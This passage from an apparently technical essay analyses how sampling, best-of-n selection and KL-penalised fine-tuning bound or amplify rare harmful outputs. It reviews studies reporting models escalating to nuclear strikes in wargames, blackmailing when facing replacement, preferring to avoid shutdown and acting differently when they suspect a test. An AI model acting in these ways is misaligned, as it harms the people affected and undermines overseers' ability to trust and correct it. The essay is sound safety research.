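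Longer training removes some of this accidental protection, and it may also weaken the penalty. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) found that the KL penalty increasingly dominated training until the model hardly changed. Its method keeps the penalty but periodically replaces the reference model, against which the penalty measures divergence, with a recent copy of the model in training. If each stage reached its optimum before the replacement, two stages at β = 0.1 would have the same result as one stage at β = 0.05, and three stages the same as one at β = 0.033. With β still set to 0.1, the probability of the harmful plan in the running example would rise from 0.07% after the first stage to 10% after the second and 94% after the third.

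## Does the learned distribution make dangerous behaviour improbable?

The quantilizer's guarantee is useful only if the harm rate of its base distribution is low. If that rate is 7% instead of the running example's one in a million, the guarantee limits a 0.1-quantilizer's harm rate only to 70%. The base rate also has to be low in the situations where serious harm is possible, not just on average over all prompts. Researchers have tested a few such situations, including with models that had no fine-tuning, and found rates between several per cent and about half. Not all of those rates measure a tendency to do harm, and changes to the training text can lower some of them considerably.

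### A base model in a wargame

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, had language models run eight imaginary nations for 14 simulated days. Each day, the model read a summary of events, wrote out some private reasoning for each nation, and chose from 27 actions that ranged from trade agreements to nuclear strikes. One model played all eight nations in a run. Each model had ten runs from each of three starting points: a neutral one, an invasion and a cyberattack. Four of the five models had gone through training on human feedback. The fifth, GPT-4-Base, was a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 without it. From the neutral start, the models' actions included these shares of violence:

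| Model | Violent but not nuclear | Nuclear |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Base | 5.65% | 7.08% |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.00% | 0.21% |
| Llama-2-Chat | 2.58% | 0.20% |
| Claude 2 | 0.03% | 0 |
| GPT-4 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-4-Base once justified a nuclear attack by writing that many countries have nuclear weapons and that, since it had them too, it should use them.

The 7% may not reflect a tendency to escalate. A model picking at random from 27 actions would choose one of any two given actions 7.4% of the time. GPT-4-Base's nuclear rate was also almost the same from all three starting points (7.1%, 7.1% and 6.7%), as we would expect if the situation had little effect on its choices. Base models are not trained to follow long instructions, and Rivera and colleagues expected this one to give less precise answers than the others.

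Near-random choice still weakens the argument that sampling is safe. A menu that lists a nuclear strike next to a trade deal removes much of the protection that rarity provides, because the model no longer has to come up with the strike itself. Software that lets a model act often similarly gives it a list of the tools it may use.

Fine-tuning did not always produce a safer model than its base. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Perez and colleagues in which more training on human feedback made models more likely to say they would prefer to avoid being shut down. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), a later study of simulated nuclear crises, fine-tuned frontier models were often willing to use tactical nuclear weapons. The median escalation by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 rose from 175 in open-ended scenarios to 900 in those with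 a deadline, on a scale that puts an expanded nuclear campaign at 725. The two wargames differ too much for a direct comparison, but the deadline result suggests that a model's rate of dangerous behaviour can depend heavily on the scenario.

### Likely text and likely conduct

A base model's prediction depends on what kind of document the prompt appears to come from. Let k stand for a kind of document, such as a news report or a thriller. The probability that harm follows a prompt x is then

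$$P(\text{harm} \mid x) = \sum_k P(k \mid x)\,P(\text{harm} \mid x, k)$$

A dangerous behaviour can be improbable on average over all prompts but likely on a particular kind of prompt. In an example with invented numbers, a prompt describes a powerful AI whose owners are about to switch it off, and the model gives a probability of 30% to the text being a thriller and 70% to its being a technical report. If the AI turns on its owners in half of such thrillers and in one such report in 10,000, the probability of betrayal is about 15%, nearly all of it from the thrillers. If only one prompt in 150,000 is of this kind, and no other prompt leads to harm, the average probability of harm over all prompts is about one in a million.

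Even factual writing gives a distorted picture of how people behave, because people write more about unusual events. Suppose that one person in 10,000 who learns an embarrassing secret about a colleague uses it for blackmail, and that a case of blackmail is 1,000 times more likely to end up in writing than a case where nothing happened. About 9% of the written cases would then involve blackmail. A model that matched those texts perfectly would overstate the real frequency of blackmail by a factor of about 900.

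Rivera and colleagues suggest that something like this happened in their wargame, where the models acted less cautiously than people tend to in similar exercises. Academic work on international relations mostly analyses how conflicts escalate, so a model trained on it may have learned from far more text about escalation than about restraint. They present this explanation as a hypothesis for future experiments to test.

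This weakens the argument for sampling, especially in dramatic situations. A request to repair software looks like the start of an ordinary technical exchange, which is very unlikely to continue with betrayal. But an AI agent that discovers a plan to replace it is in a situation that people have mostly encountered in fiction.

### Blackmail and stories about AI

Anthropic built a test around such a situation in 2025. A model acting as an AI agent in a simulated company learns that it faces replacement and has personal information it could use as a threat. Claude models sometimes chose blackmail. Anthropic later said it had traced the behaviour to internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation, and that its fine-tuning at the time had made the behaviour neither worse nor better (Gulf News, *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic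 says*). In The Next Web's (2026) summary, the test resembled the usual premise of stories about evil AI, and Claude did what those stories describe.

If Anthropic's explanation is right, the learned distribution itself made blackmail fairly probable, and fine-tuning failed to correct this. But Anthropic offered the explanation as a belief, and results from other models complicate it. In an online replication with seven smaller models, Gemma 3 12B blackmailed in 28% of runs, Ministral 8B in 18% and Llama 3.1 70B in 3%, while three models never did. All seven presumably learned from a great deal of internet text about evil AI, so differences in training must also matter.

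The prompt also affected the rates. In the replication, adding three lines that told the model to use all available information, including personal information, to achieve its goals raised Ministral's rate from 18% to 68% and Gemma's from 28% to 61%. Ministral's rate rose nearly fourfold, which is about the largest increase that a quantilizer with q = 0.26 could produce. Direct commands to avoid such behaviour were less dependable, as Anthropic found that models often disobeyed them.

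### Changing what the training text contains about AI

The best way to test the explanation is to change the training text and measure the effect. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four base models of 6.9 billion parameters that differed only in their training text about AI. They trained the first on ordinary web text. For the second, they removed documents that mentioned AI, about 9% of the total. For the other two, they kept the ordinary text and added synthetic documents about AIs in high-stakes situations, which made up about 1% of the training data. The AIs behaved badly in the documents added for one model and well in those added for the other.

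They then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 questions with two possible actions. One action in each pair was misaligned, meaning that it went against what the AI's developers intended, and offered the AI some advantage such as more resources or escape from shutdown. The added documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions. The other 1,503 tested whether any effect carried over to new situations. The base models chose the misaligned action at these rates:

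| Training text | Questions the added documents covered | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Documents about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Random guessing would pick the misaligned action 50% of the time, so the 45% rate is weak evidence that ordinary web text teaches a model to misbehave. The rate may partly reflect a small model's poor ability to distinguish between the options. However, a model of the same size trained on little text about AI chose the misaligned action less often, which suggests that the questions were not simply too hard. Adding more stories about bad AI to the training data had a modest effect on the questions the stories covered and no effect on the others.

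The fall to 9% is the most informative result, because a model can score that low only by consistently picking the aligned action, whichever option comes first. The score fell similarly on questions the training documents did not cover, so the model did not just memorise answers. For each covered question, Tice and colleagues had given the model thousands of documents, many of which explain why the AI rejected the tempting action. They suggest that such examples teach a model more than leaving AI out of its training data does.

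Marks and colleagues describe an experiment that may help explain why descriptions of AI affect a model's behaviour. Researchers trained a model on many versions of the sentence "The AI Assistant Pangolin responds in German". When they later told the model to answer as Pangolin, it answered in German, although its training had included no examples of Pangolin doing so. A model can therefore learn to act as a character from descriptions of that character.

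A fivefold reduction is useful, but a quantilizer with q = 0.2 could cancel it. A 9% harm rate is also far above the one in a million in the running example, although every question included a harmful action as an option and ordinary use does not always present one.

Tice and colleagues then fine-tuned all four models in the same way, on example conversations and on pairs of better and worse answers. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model whose training data included text about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained with extra stories about bad AI also did better than the ordinary one, possibly because a model with a clear concept of bad behaviour is easier to train out of it. Adding the good examples only in the last 1% of base training worked nearly as well as adding them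 throughout, with misalignment rates of 15.2% and 13.2% after fine-tuning. The study did not include reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which is now common.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, reports a test on three copies of a model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini. During midtraining, a stage between the main pretraining and fine-tuning, the researchers gave one copy 230,000 documents about well-behaved AI, gave another the same number about badly behaved AI, and gave the third neither set. All three then went through reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

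On the two-option questions, the three copies ranked in the expected order, with smaller gaps than before. On most tests in ordinary conversation, the two copies with extra documents scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the third. When the model acted as an agent, for example with a chance to break rules secretly or cheat on an impossible coding task, the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly. The blackmail test was one of the exceptions, and the copy trained on good examples behaved better on it. The researchers suspect that documents of either kind make alignment more prominent, so the model learns good behaviour more readily in later training. If so, the extra documents do not work mainly by making one kind of story more likely than another.

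### How easily fine-tuning overrides the training text

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, examined how much contrary evidence it takes to undo what a model learned from such documents. They invented a world in which an AI sends out trading ships and can either follow a charter of seven rules or maximise profit by choosing the cheapest crew. They trained one group of models on 190 million tokens of documents about AIs that follow the charter. They then fine-tuned these models on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit favoured the same choice, and tested them on cases where the two conflicted.

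The largest model, GLM-4.5-Air, followed the charter in 90% of these cases. When Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the fine-tuning examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured profit over the charter, the rate fell to 13%. The effect of documents about profit-seeking AIs was also easy to override. A model trained on them chose profit in 92% of cases, but this fell to 46% when 2% of the examples were contrary ones.

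The two charter models behaved very differently but gave similar answers in conversation. Both showed knowledge of the rules, and they stated a preference for rule-following over profit at roughly equal rates. A developer who only asked the model about its motives would have missed the change in its behaviour.

The documents also had limited influence on rules that the fine-tuning examples never demonstrated. GLM-4.5-Air applied two such rules in 53% of cases after training on documents about the charter and in 19% after training on unrelated text. For a model with 27 billion parameters, the figures were 37% and 26%. The benefit shrank further when the researchers removed examples of AIs following these two rules from the documents and left only descriptions. This matters because developers cannot demonstrate good behaviour in every dangerous situation.

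Nothing in this experiment involves serious harm, and a preference about ship crews may be easier to reverse than an aversion to killing people. Still, it shows directly that a small number of later examples can reverse a tendency set by a large amount of training text. A low rate of harm in a base model therefore needs checking again after fine-tuning.

Documents written to match the later training have given more encouraging results. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained models on documents discussing their model spec, the developer's statement of how the model should behave. They report that this substantially reduced misaligned behaviour in agents. Anthropic similarly found that demonstrations of good behaviour were not enough to stop Claude's blackmail, and that teaching the model why the behaviour was wrong worked best. Baines and colleagues accept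 that such documents help when the fine-tuning examples cover everything the developers want, but have doubts about using them to make up for examples that are missing or wrong.

### The Assistant and the story around it

According to the persona account of Marks and colleagues, a fine-tuned model's safety depends largely on which character it plays. The Assistant is an AI character, so it can take on traits from fictional machines such as HAL 9000.

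Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other assistants, and started its private reasoning with a sentence about being careful not to reveal its secret goal. The model completed the sentence with "making paperclips", the standard goal of runaway AIs in thought experiments. Nothing in Claude's fine-tuning would plausibly reward that goal, so it almost certainly came from the training text. But because the researchers had already written that there was a secret goal, the example is poor evidence of how often such content would appear unprompted.

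The account also suggests ways to lower the rate. For example, training a model on insecure code does not make it malicious in other subjects if the training prompts explicitly ask for such code, because writing it is then a sign of obedience. The account's proponents also expect dangerous behaviour to take familiar forms, such as ambition or resentment, which would make it easier to test for than the behaviour of a wholly alien system.

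Under two of the possibilities they discuss, a trustworthy Assistant would not be enough to make the model trustworthy. The model might simulate a whole story in which a sincerely helpful AI is later corrupted. The plot would make betrayal likely, but examining the character's goals would not reveal this because the character has no plan to turn bad. Fine-tuning might also teach the model when to switch characters. For example, a model trained to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics could switch to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020. Users would then get a misleading answer even though neither character had lied.

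Fine-tuning also appears to change more than what the model writes as the Assistant. Marks and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 complete a user's message in which a coin toss decided between a harmless probability problem and a plan to poison a city's water. The model assigned the harmless outcome a probability of 88% and the poisoning 1%. Over many versions of the test, the base model typically assigned each outcome about 50%. A pure predictor would not favour one side of a coin, so the fine-tuned model was no longer purely predicting text. In this case the change made the dangerous outcome less likely, but it also means that measurements on a base model, whether good or bad, cannot be assumed to hold for the assistant built from it.

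### Rates and situations that tests miss

A test with no failures only limits how high the failure rate can be. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p) to the power of n. Setting this to 5% gives

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Rates above 3/n are therefore unlikely, but any lower rate remains possible. Confirming a rate below one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure. Tice and colleagues asked each of their 4,174 questions in eight formats. Even if a model had given only aligned answers, and all of them had been independent, its misaligned rate could still have been as high as one in 11,000.

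Trials are often not independent. GPT-4 took roughly 23,000 actions over its 30 runs of the wargame without a nuclear strike. Treating each action as a separate trial would put the limit at about one strike in 7,600 actions. But each nation's actions affect what the others do next, so it is safer to count each run as a single trial. On that count, 30 runs without a strike are compatible with a strike in nearly one in ten runs.

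When a question has fixed options, researchers can avoid much of this problem by reading the model's probability for each option directly, however small it is. A free-form plan could be worded in countless ways, so researchers have to estimate the total probability across those wordings.

Running more trials does not show how a model behaves in situations the tests leave out. Test designers usually choose situations that tempt a model to misbehave, so the rates they measure probably overstate the average in ordinary use, but a situation they did not think of could be worse than any they tried. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described a model built for long tasks. Limited use inside the company revealed new kinds of failure that the existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from those failures.

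A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. When Anthropic told Claude to decide whether the blackmail scenario was real before acting, Claude misbehaved more often after stating that it was real than after stating that it was a test. A low rate of misbehaviour in an obviously artificial scenario is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Claude could be behaving better in tests because it believes someone is watching. The difference could equally come from prediction, since a character in a story who believes the stakes are real would also act differently from one taking an exam.

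## What changes as more samples are drawn and the best is kept

Best-of-n draws n samples and returns the one with the highest score. As n grows, it becomes more likely to return the outputs that score highest, including any that are harmful.

### The best-of-n distribution

Let F(a) be the probability that a single sample scores no higher than output a, and F⁻(a) the probability that it scores strictly lower. The best of n samples scores no higher than a only if all n do, which has probability F(a)ⁿ. Subtracting the chance that all n score strictly lower leaves the probability that best-of-n returns a. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, state the result for outputs that all have different scores:

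$$Q_n(a) = F(a)^n - F^-(a)^n$$

A simpler argument limits how far this can exceed the base probability γ(a). Best-of-n can return a only if a is among the n samples, and the chance of that is at most n times γ(a):

$$Q_n(a) \le n\,\gamma(a)$$

A quantilizer with q = 1/n has the same cap, so Taylor's bound carries over, and the expected harm is at most n times that of a plain sample. In the running example, best-of-n gives these results:

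| n | Fails | Succeeds honestly | Succeeds by serious harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 20% | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 10 | 11% | 89% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1,000 | almost 0 | 99.9% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 100,000 | 0 | 90% | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 0 | 37% | 63% |

Best-of-ten still fails 11% of the time, while a quantilizer with q = 0.1, which has the same cap, never fails here. At a million samples, best-of-n is somewhat safer than the matching quantilizer, which always returns the harmful plan, because there is a 37% chance that the harmful plan is not among the million candidates.

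The benefits of a larger n shrink quickly. Beirami and colleagues prove that a best-of-n output beats a plain sample at most n/(n + 1) of the time. Increasing n from 10 to 1,000 raises this limit from 91% to 99.9%, but it also raises the cap on harm a hundredfold.

To find the KL divergence, rank all outputs by score and give each one a position u between 0 and 1. A plain sample is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking. The best of n lands at u with density nuⁿ⁻¹, which is highest at the top, so the divergence is

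$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \ln\left(n u^{n-1}\right) du = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The formula gives 1.4 nats for n = 10, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 12.8 for n = 1,000,000. Beirami and colleagues prove that it is an upper limit, although many papers treat it as exact. Suppose a model answers "yes" or "no" with equal probability and the score favours "yes". Selection can at most make the answer always "yes", a divergence of 0.69 nats, but the formula's value keeps growing with n. The formula is accurate when the model is unlikely to write the same output twice in n draws. If no output has a probability above one in a billion, the error at n = 1,000 is at most 0.002 nats.

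Training can build this kind of selection into a model. Meta fine-tuned Llama 2 partly on best-of-n outputs, and *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) lists several methods that train a model so that a single sample matches the best-of-n distribution. A single draw from such a model could be up to n times as likely to be harmful as a draw from the original. If the developer then applied best-of-n to the new model, the limit would rise to n² times.

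### How quality responds to more samples

In 2022, OpenAI researchers published an early, careful measurement of this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings were too expensive for the number of comparisons they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs, which the researchers used to train smaller proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then selected outputs with a proxy and scored them with the large model. The experiment therefore measures how far two reward models diverge, and the gap between a reward model and people could be different.

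With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the true reward from best-of-n followed the formula

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where α and β depend on the proxy. The researchers chose this formula using results up to n = 1,000 and then tested it successfully up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The reward peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, which is four times the divergence. If the peak is at n = 100, for example, the formula implies that the gain disappears only at about five million samples, well outside the range they tested. Best-of-n does its damage slowly because each extra nat takes nearly three times as many samples.

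Proxies trained on more comparisons gave better results and were harder to exploit, but the 2022 paper found no simple rule for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their theoretical model, the true rewards of the possible outputs are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A fraction p of these outputs is relevant to any given prompt, and the designer has M comparisons showing which of two outputs is better. They prove that a policy with KL divergence K from the base policy gains at most

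$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

The second term reflects how much the designer can learn from M comparisons. They cover at most 2M outputs and give no information about any others, so the designer can do no better than pick the best relevant output among those 2M. Once K exceeds this term, the limit stops rising. For best-of-n, K is about ln n − 1, so with 100 times as much data, the limit would keep rising until n was between 10 and 100 times as large. The limit on the quality gain would rise much less, by about a quarter when going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 if every output is relevant to every prompt.

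Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter model as the reference and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The rule accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in their results for both best-of-n and reward tilting.

The rule assumes that rewards are normally distributed, which leaves out rare disasters, so it is a guide only to ordinary quality. The experiment's training pool contained 600 outputs for each of 1,000 prompts. If every output had a one-in-a-million chance of containing a particular disastrous plan, that plan would have a 45% chance of appearing anywhere in the pool. If it never appeared, the comparisons could lower its rating only through generalisation from other outputs.

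In the running example, quality also peaks early. Suppose again that the harmful plan does 1,000 units of harm. For moderate n, the average true value of the output is then about 1 − 0.8ⁿ − 0.001n, which peaks at 0.97 when n is 24 and drops to about zero near n = 1,000, while the average proxy reward keeps rising. At n = 100, the average true value has already fallen to 0.9, but the system returns the harmful plan only once in 10,000 tasks, so a test of 1,000 tasks would most likely show only honest successes.

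### Finding the point where selection starts to hurt

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) defines inference-time reward hacking as a fall in the average true reward while the proxy reward and the KL divergence keep rising. The paper compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. Similarly, the output with the highest proxy reward is often one that the proxy overrates.

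Their main theorem is that, as n grows, the average true reward either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once. It can therefore rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall steadily. They call the rise and fall inevitable in the abstract, but it is only one of the four patterns the theorem allows.

The theorem is also stated too broadly, since it covers any bounded true reward. Suppose an output is good if its proxy reward is between the 50th and 99th percentiles or above the 99.99th, and worthless otherwise. The chance that best-of-n returns a good output is then

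$$0.99^n - 0.5^n + 1 - 0.9999^n$$

This rises to 93% at n = 6, falls to about 5% near n = 460, and then climbs towards 100%, so it changes direction twice. The theorem's conclusion does hold for best-of-n if the true reward itself changes direction at most once as the proxy reward increases. Designers rarely know whether it does, so steady improvement up to the largest n they have tested doesn't rule out a decline at a larger n.

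Khalaf and colleagues study two less greedy alternatives to best-of-n. Soft best-of-n draws n candidates and picks one with probability proportional to exp(λ × proxy reward). Setting λ to zero gives a plain sample, and a very large λ gives ordinary best-of-n. Best-of-Poisson keeps the best of a random number of samples that averages μ + 1. When best-of-Poisson and the reward-tilted distribution have the same average proxy reward, their KL divergences differ by at most 0.007 nats, so best-of-Poisson closely imitates ideal fine-tuning with a KL penalty but needs no training. Because both methods can return only outputs they have drawn, soft best-of-n can multiply an output's probability by at most n, and best-of-Poisson by at most μ + 1.

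HedgeTune is an algorithm for choosing n, λ or μ. It takes a set of outputs with both proxy and true scores and calculates the setting at which the average true reward stops rising. In soft best-of-n, raising λ increases the average true reward as long as, among the outputs the system currently selects, those with higher proxy rewards still tend to have higher true rewards.

In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues had a 1.4-billion-parameter model write 60,000 responses to a single prompt. They made the proxy equal to the true reward except at the top, where they reversed the relationship. Even when this affected only the top 5% of responses, well-tuned soft best-of-n achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n from n = 50 upwards. A more realistic experiment used proxies trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, some with a quarter of the labels wrong. Where hacking occurred,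 tuning λ found the peak in true reward. For proxies that always conflicted with the true reward, the best setting was λ = 0, which ignores the proxy.

HedgeTune needs true scores, which designers often lack. Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting them from a stronger but more expensive judge for a one-time calibration. This is reasonable for common errors, such as a bias toward long answers, but works less well for rare harm. The realistic experiment used 12,600 responses per prompt. If a harmful plan has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in each response, a set of that size has only a 1.3% chance of containing it. Calibrating on a set without the plan would give designers no reason to stop at n = 24.

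### Marking down unusual candidates

*From Curiosity to Caution* penalises unusual responses without using true scores. A small network learns to predict the reward model's internal activity on typical responses, and the size of its error on a new response measures how unusual that response is.

The experiments used a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and up to 512 samples per question. The small network learned only from answers to GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. MATH-500 contains harder mathematics, and BIG-Bench Hard contains difficult reasoning tasks of other kinds. The percentages show the highest accuracy at any n, followed by the accuracy at n = 512:

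| Choosing by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 79.3%, then 71.5% | 11.5%, then 8.5% | 17.3%, then 1.7% |
| Reward minus the penalty | 82.6%, then 81.1% | 12.3%, then 10.1% | 18.5%, then 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3%, then 80.3% | 13.6%, then 11.9% | 22.9%, then 22.1% |

On GSM8K, the penalty removed most of the decline and raised the peak. On the two harder sets, choosing the most typical response and ignoring the reward worked best. The reward model was evidently so unreliable there that using its ratings made the results worse.

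In one case, a long, wrong answer that also ignored the required format had the reward model's highest score among 1,000 candidates, but the penalty moved it to 996th place. Unusual formatting is much easier to measure than unusual intentions, so this is weak evidence that the penalty would catch a harmful plan in ordinary prose. The results also depended on the small network being fairly limited. Larger versions predicted the reward model's activity more accurately but lowered final accuracy, because they also predicted it well on unusual responses.

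According to the same paper, an earlier method limited how far the whole distribution of selected outputs could move from the base model. The method stopped quality from falling as n grew, but rarely beat ordinary best-of-n with a well-chosen n. Protecting against every unusual output lowers quality somewhat, because some unusual outputs are better.

### Many draws without selection

Harmful outputs also accumulate when a system answers many requests with one sample each. If one sample in a million is a harmful plan, 100 million draws produce about 100 harmful plans, and the chance of producing none is practically zero. With best-of-ten on every request, the number rises to about 1,000.

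A million separate draws and one best-of-a-million selection both have a 63% chance of outputting the harmful plan at least once. The separate draws also produce about 200,000 honest plans, and the harmful plan is only one output among a million, whereas best-of-a-million outputs a single plan that is probably the harmful one. Sampling therefore keeps the share of harmful outputs low but not the total harm, so it offers little protection if a single case would be a catastrophe.

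Real prompts also differ in how likely they are to produce harm. If prompt i has probability pᵢ of producing a certain behaviour, the chance of seeing it at least once over N prompts is

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{N} (1 - p_i)$$

A few prompts may contribute most of this risk, and a small test can easily miss them. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict from a small test how likely the behaviour is on the worst prompts in a much larger deployment. They measure the probability of the behaviour for each test prompt, even when it is tiny. Extreme-value theory predicts that, on a suitable scale, the highest values will fall roughly on a straight line, so they fit a line to the top ten and extend it to larger numbers of prompts.

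On this scale, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts reduces the negative logarithm of the worst prompt's probability by a constant factor. In an example with invented numbers, a test shows that the worst prompt in 100 has a one-in-100-million chance of producing the behaviour and the worst in 1,000 has a one-in-a-million chance. The forecast then continues as follows:

| Number of prompts | Chance of the behaviour on the worst prompt |
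|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 2,400 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 340 |

A developer who ran each of the 1,000 test prompts once would almost certainly see no failure at all.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using two Claude models and their base models. Across all settings, 72% of the forecasts for the worst prompt were within a factor of ten of the true value. The forecasts were off by a factor of about 50 on average, so some of the errors were very large. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the test prompts, was off by a factor of about 250 on average and underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method. Underestimates matter more than overestimates because they give developers false confidence.

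The method also worked fairly well for system prompts that might lead a model to seek power or avoid being shut down, though those tests used multiple-choice questions, which may not reflect what a model does in open-ended work. The largest deployments in the study were only about a thousand times the size of the test, and their prompts all came from the same source as the test prompts. In real use, people adapt their prompts to the model, and someone who tries hundreds of prompts and keeps the one that gets a harmful response is also selecting for a high score, where the score measures harm.

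### Selecting at every step of a long task

Long tasks weaken the guarantee much faster than large numbers of requests do. Suppose a system works in T steps and chooses from the top fraction q of its options at each one. The caps for the separate steps then multiply:

$$\frac{Q(a_1, \dots, a_T)}{\gamma(a_1, \dots, a_T)} \le \left(\frac{1}{q}\right)^T$$

Choosing each step from the better half can at most double that step's probability. Over 20 steps, however, this can make a sequence up to 2²⁰, or about a million, times more probable. For a harmful plan with a base probability of one in a million, the upper limit is then about 100%.

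To see how close a system can come to this worst case, suppose the harmful plan consists of 20 decisions, each of which the base model would make half the time. Its base probability is one in 1,048,576. If the score favours the harmful option at every step, the result depends heavily on where the selection takes place:

| Selection | Chance of the harmful plan |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,048,576 |
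| Best of two complete plans | 1 in 524,288 |
| Best of two options at each step | 1 in 315 |
| Top half of the options at each step | Certain |

The second and third rows require the same amount of generated text, but selecting at each step makes the harmful plan about 1,700 times more probable than selecting among complete plans does. Very strong selection among complete plans is impractical because it requires drawing a million samples. Selecting at each step largely avoids this problem.

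The worst case requires a score that favours the harmful plan from early on. If the score favours the harmful option at only five of the 20 steps and rates the options equally at the others, keeping the higher-scoring half at each step makes the plan only 32 times more probable. But developers have good reason to want a score that predicts the final reward early. Beirami and colleagues describe a version of best-of-n that chooses among n continuations for each block of text, and cite an argument that the score for an unfinished text should predict the reward of the finished one. If the final reward wrongly favours the harmful plan, a score that predicts it accurately will favour that plan from the first step.

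The same process looks much milder when measured by KL divergence. Beirami and colleagues prove that the divergence from blockwise selection is at most the average number of blocks times the best-of-n formula. For the best of two over 20 blocks, this bound is 3.9 nats, the same as for the best of 128 complete outputs. But blockwise selection can make a single output at most about a million times more probable, compared with at most 128 times for selection among complete outputs. The divergence is an average over everything the system writes, so it can stay small while a few sequences become far more probable.

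Selecting among complete runs keeps the cap at n, but the system must finish all n runs before any of them takes effect. This is possible for an essay or for code in an isolated test environment, but not for an agent that sends emails or spends money as it works, unless it can simulate the results. Such an agent could instead divide a fixed amount of selection among its steps. To keep the total cap at ten over 20 steps, it would choose from the top 89% of its options at each step. Over 200 steps, it would have to keep nearly 99%, so selecting by score could barely improve its work.

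## How well a divergence penalty restrains a maximiser

Developers who fine-tune with a KL penalty hope that a policy close to the base model will do harm about as rarely as the base model does. Quantilizers and best-of-n partly support this hope, because they limit how many times more probable any single output can become. A KL limit is weaker because it applies to an average over everything the policy writes, so a policy can make one rare behaviour much more probable and still stay within the limit. The KL limit also measures distance from a model of the people the developers trust, which may not match how those people behave.

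### What a limit on an average allows

If a policy makes no output more than n times as probable as it was under the base model, its KL divergence from the base model cannot exceed ln n. However, a limit on KL divergence can still allow a particular output to become far more probable. Suppose a policy writes the harmful plan of the running example in one task out of 100 and otherwise copies the base model. It has made the plan 10,000 times more probable, but its divergence is only 0.08 nats because the other 99 tasks contribute almost nothing.

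Suppose a policy maximises its average score with a divergence limit of 6 nats. Always writing an honest plan uses 1.6 nats and scores 1. Only the harmful plan can raise the score further, so the policy uses the remaining 4.4 nats on it. The best policy within the limit is the reward-tilted distribution with β ≈ 0.042, which writes the harmful plan about 42% of the time.

Best-of-1,097 also has a divergence of at most about 6 nats, by the formula in the previous section. But it cannot make any plan more than 1,097 times as probable, so it returns the harmful plan only about 0.1% of the time. If plans of the same kind count as one outcome, its actual divergence here is 1.6 nats, whereas a maximiser with a KL limit diverges as far as the limit allows.

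Making the harmful plan rarer in the base model does not help much. If its base probability is p and the KL limit is D, a policy can raise its probability to at most

$$\frac{D + \ln 2}{\ln(1/p)}$$

For a plan with a probability of one in a million and a divergence of 6 nats, this gives 48%, a little above the actual 42%. Because p appears inside a logarithm, making the plan a thousand times rarer lowers the actual figure only to 26%. With best-of-1,097, the same change would cut the probability of harm a thousandfold, to about one in a million.

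A KL limit does give one absolute guarantee, that an output with zero probability under the base model keeps zero probability. Some other measures of distance do not, such as total variation distance, which is the amount of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other. A total variation limit of 0.1 would let a maximiser move ten percentage points of probability from the failing plans to the harmful one, even if the base model gave the harmful plan zero probability.

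### Errors with heavy tails

How much a maximiser gains from this slack depends on the errors in the reward. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy reward U as the true utility V plus an error X. They find that what happens to V as training raises U depends on how quickly large errors become rare among the base model's outputs. An error has a heavy tail if the probability that it exceeds x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows, for example as 1/x³. Otherwise its tail is light, as with a normal distribution.

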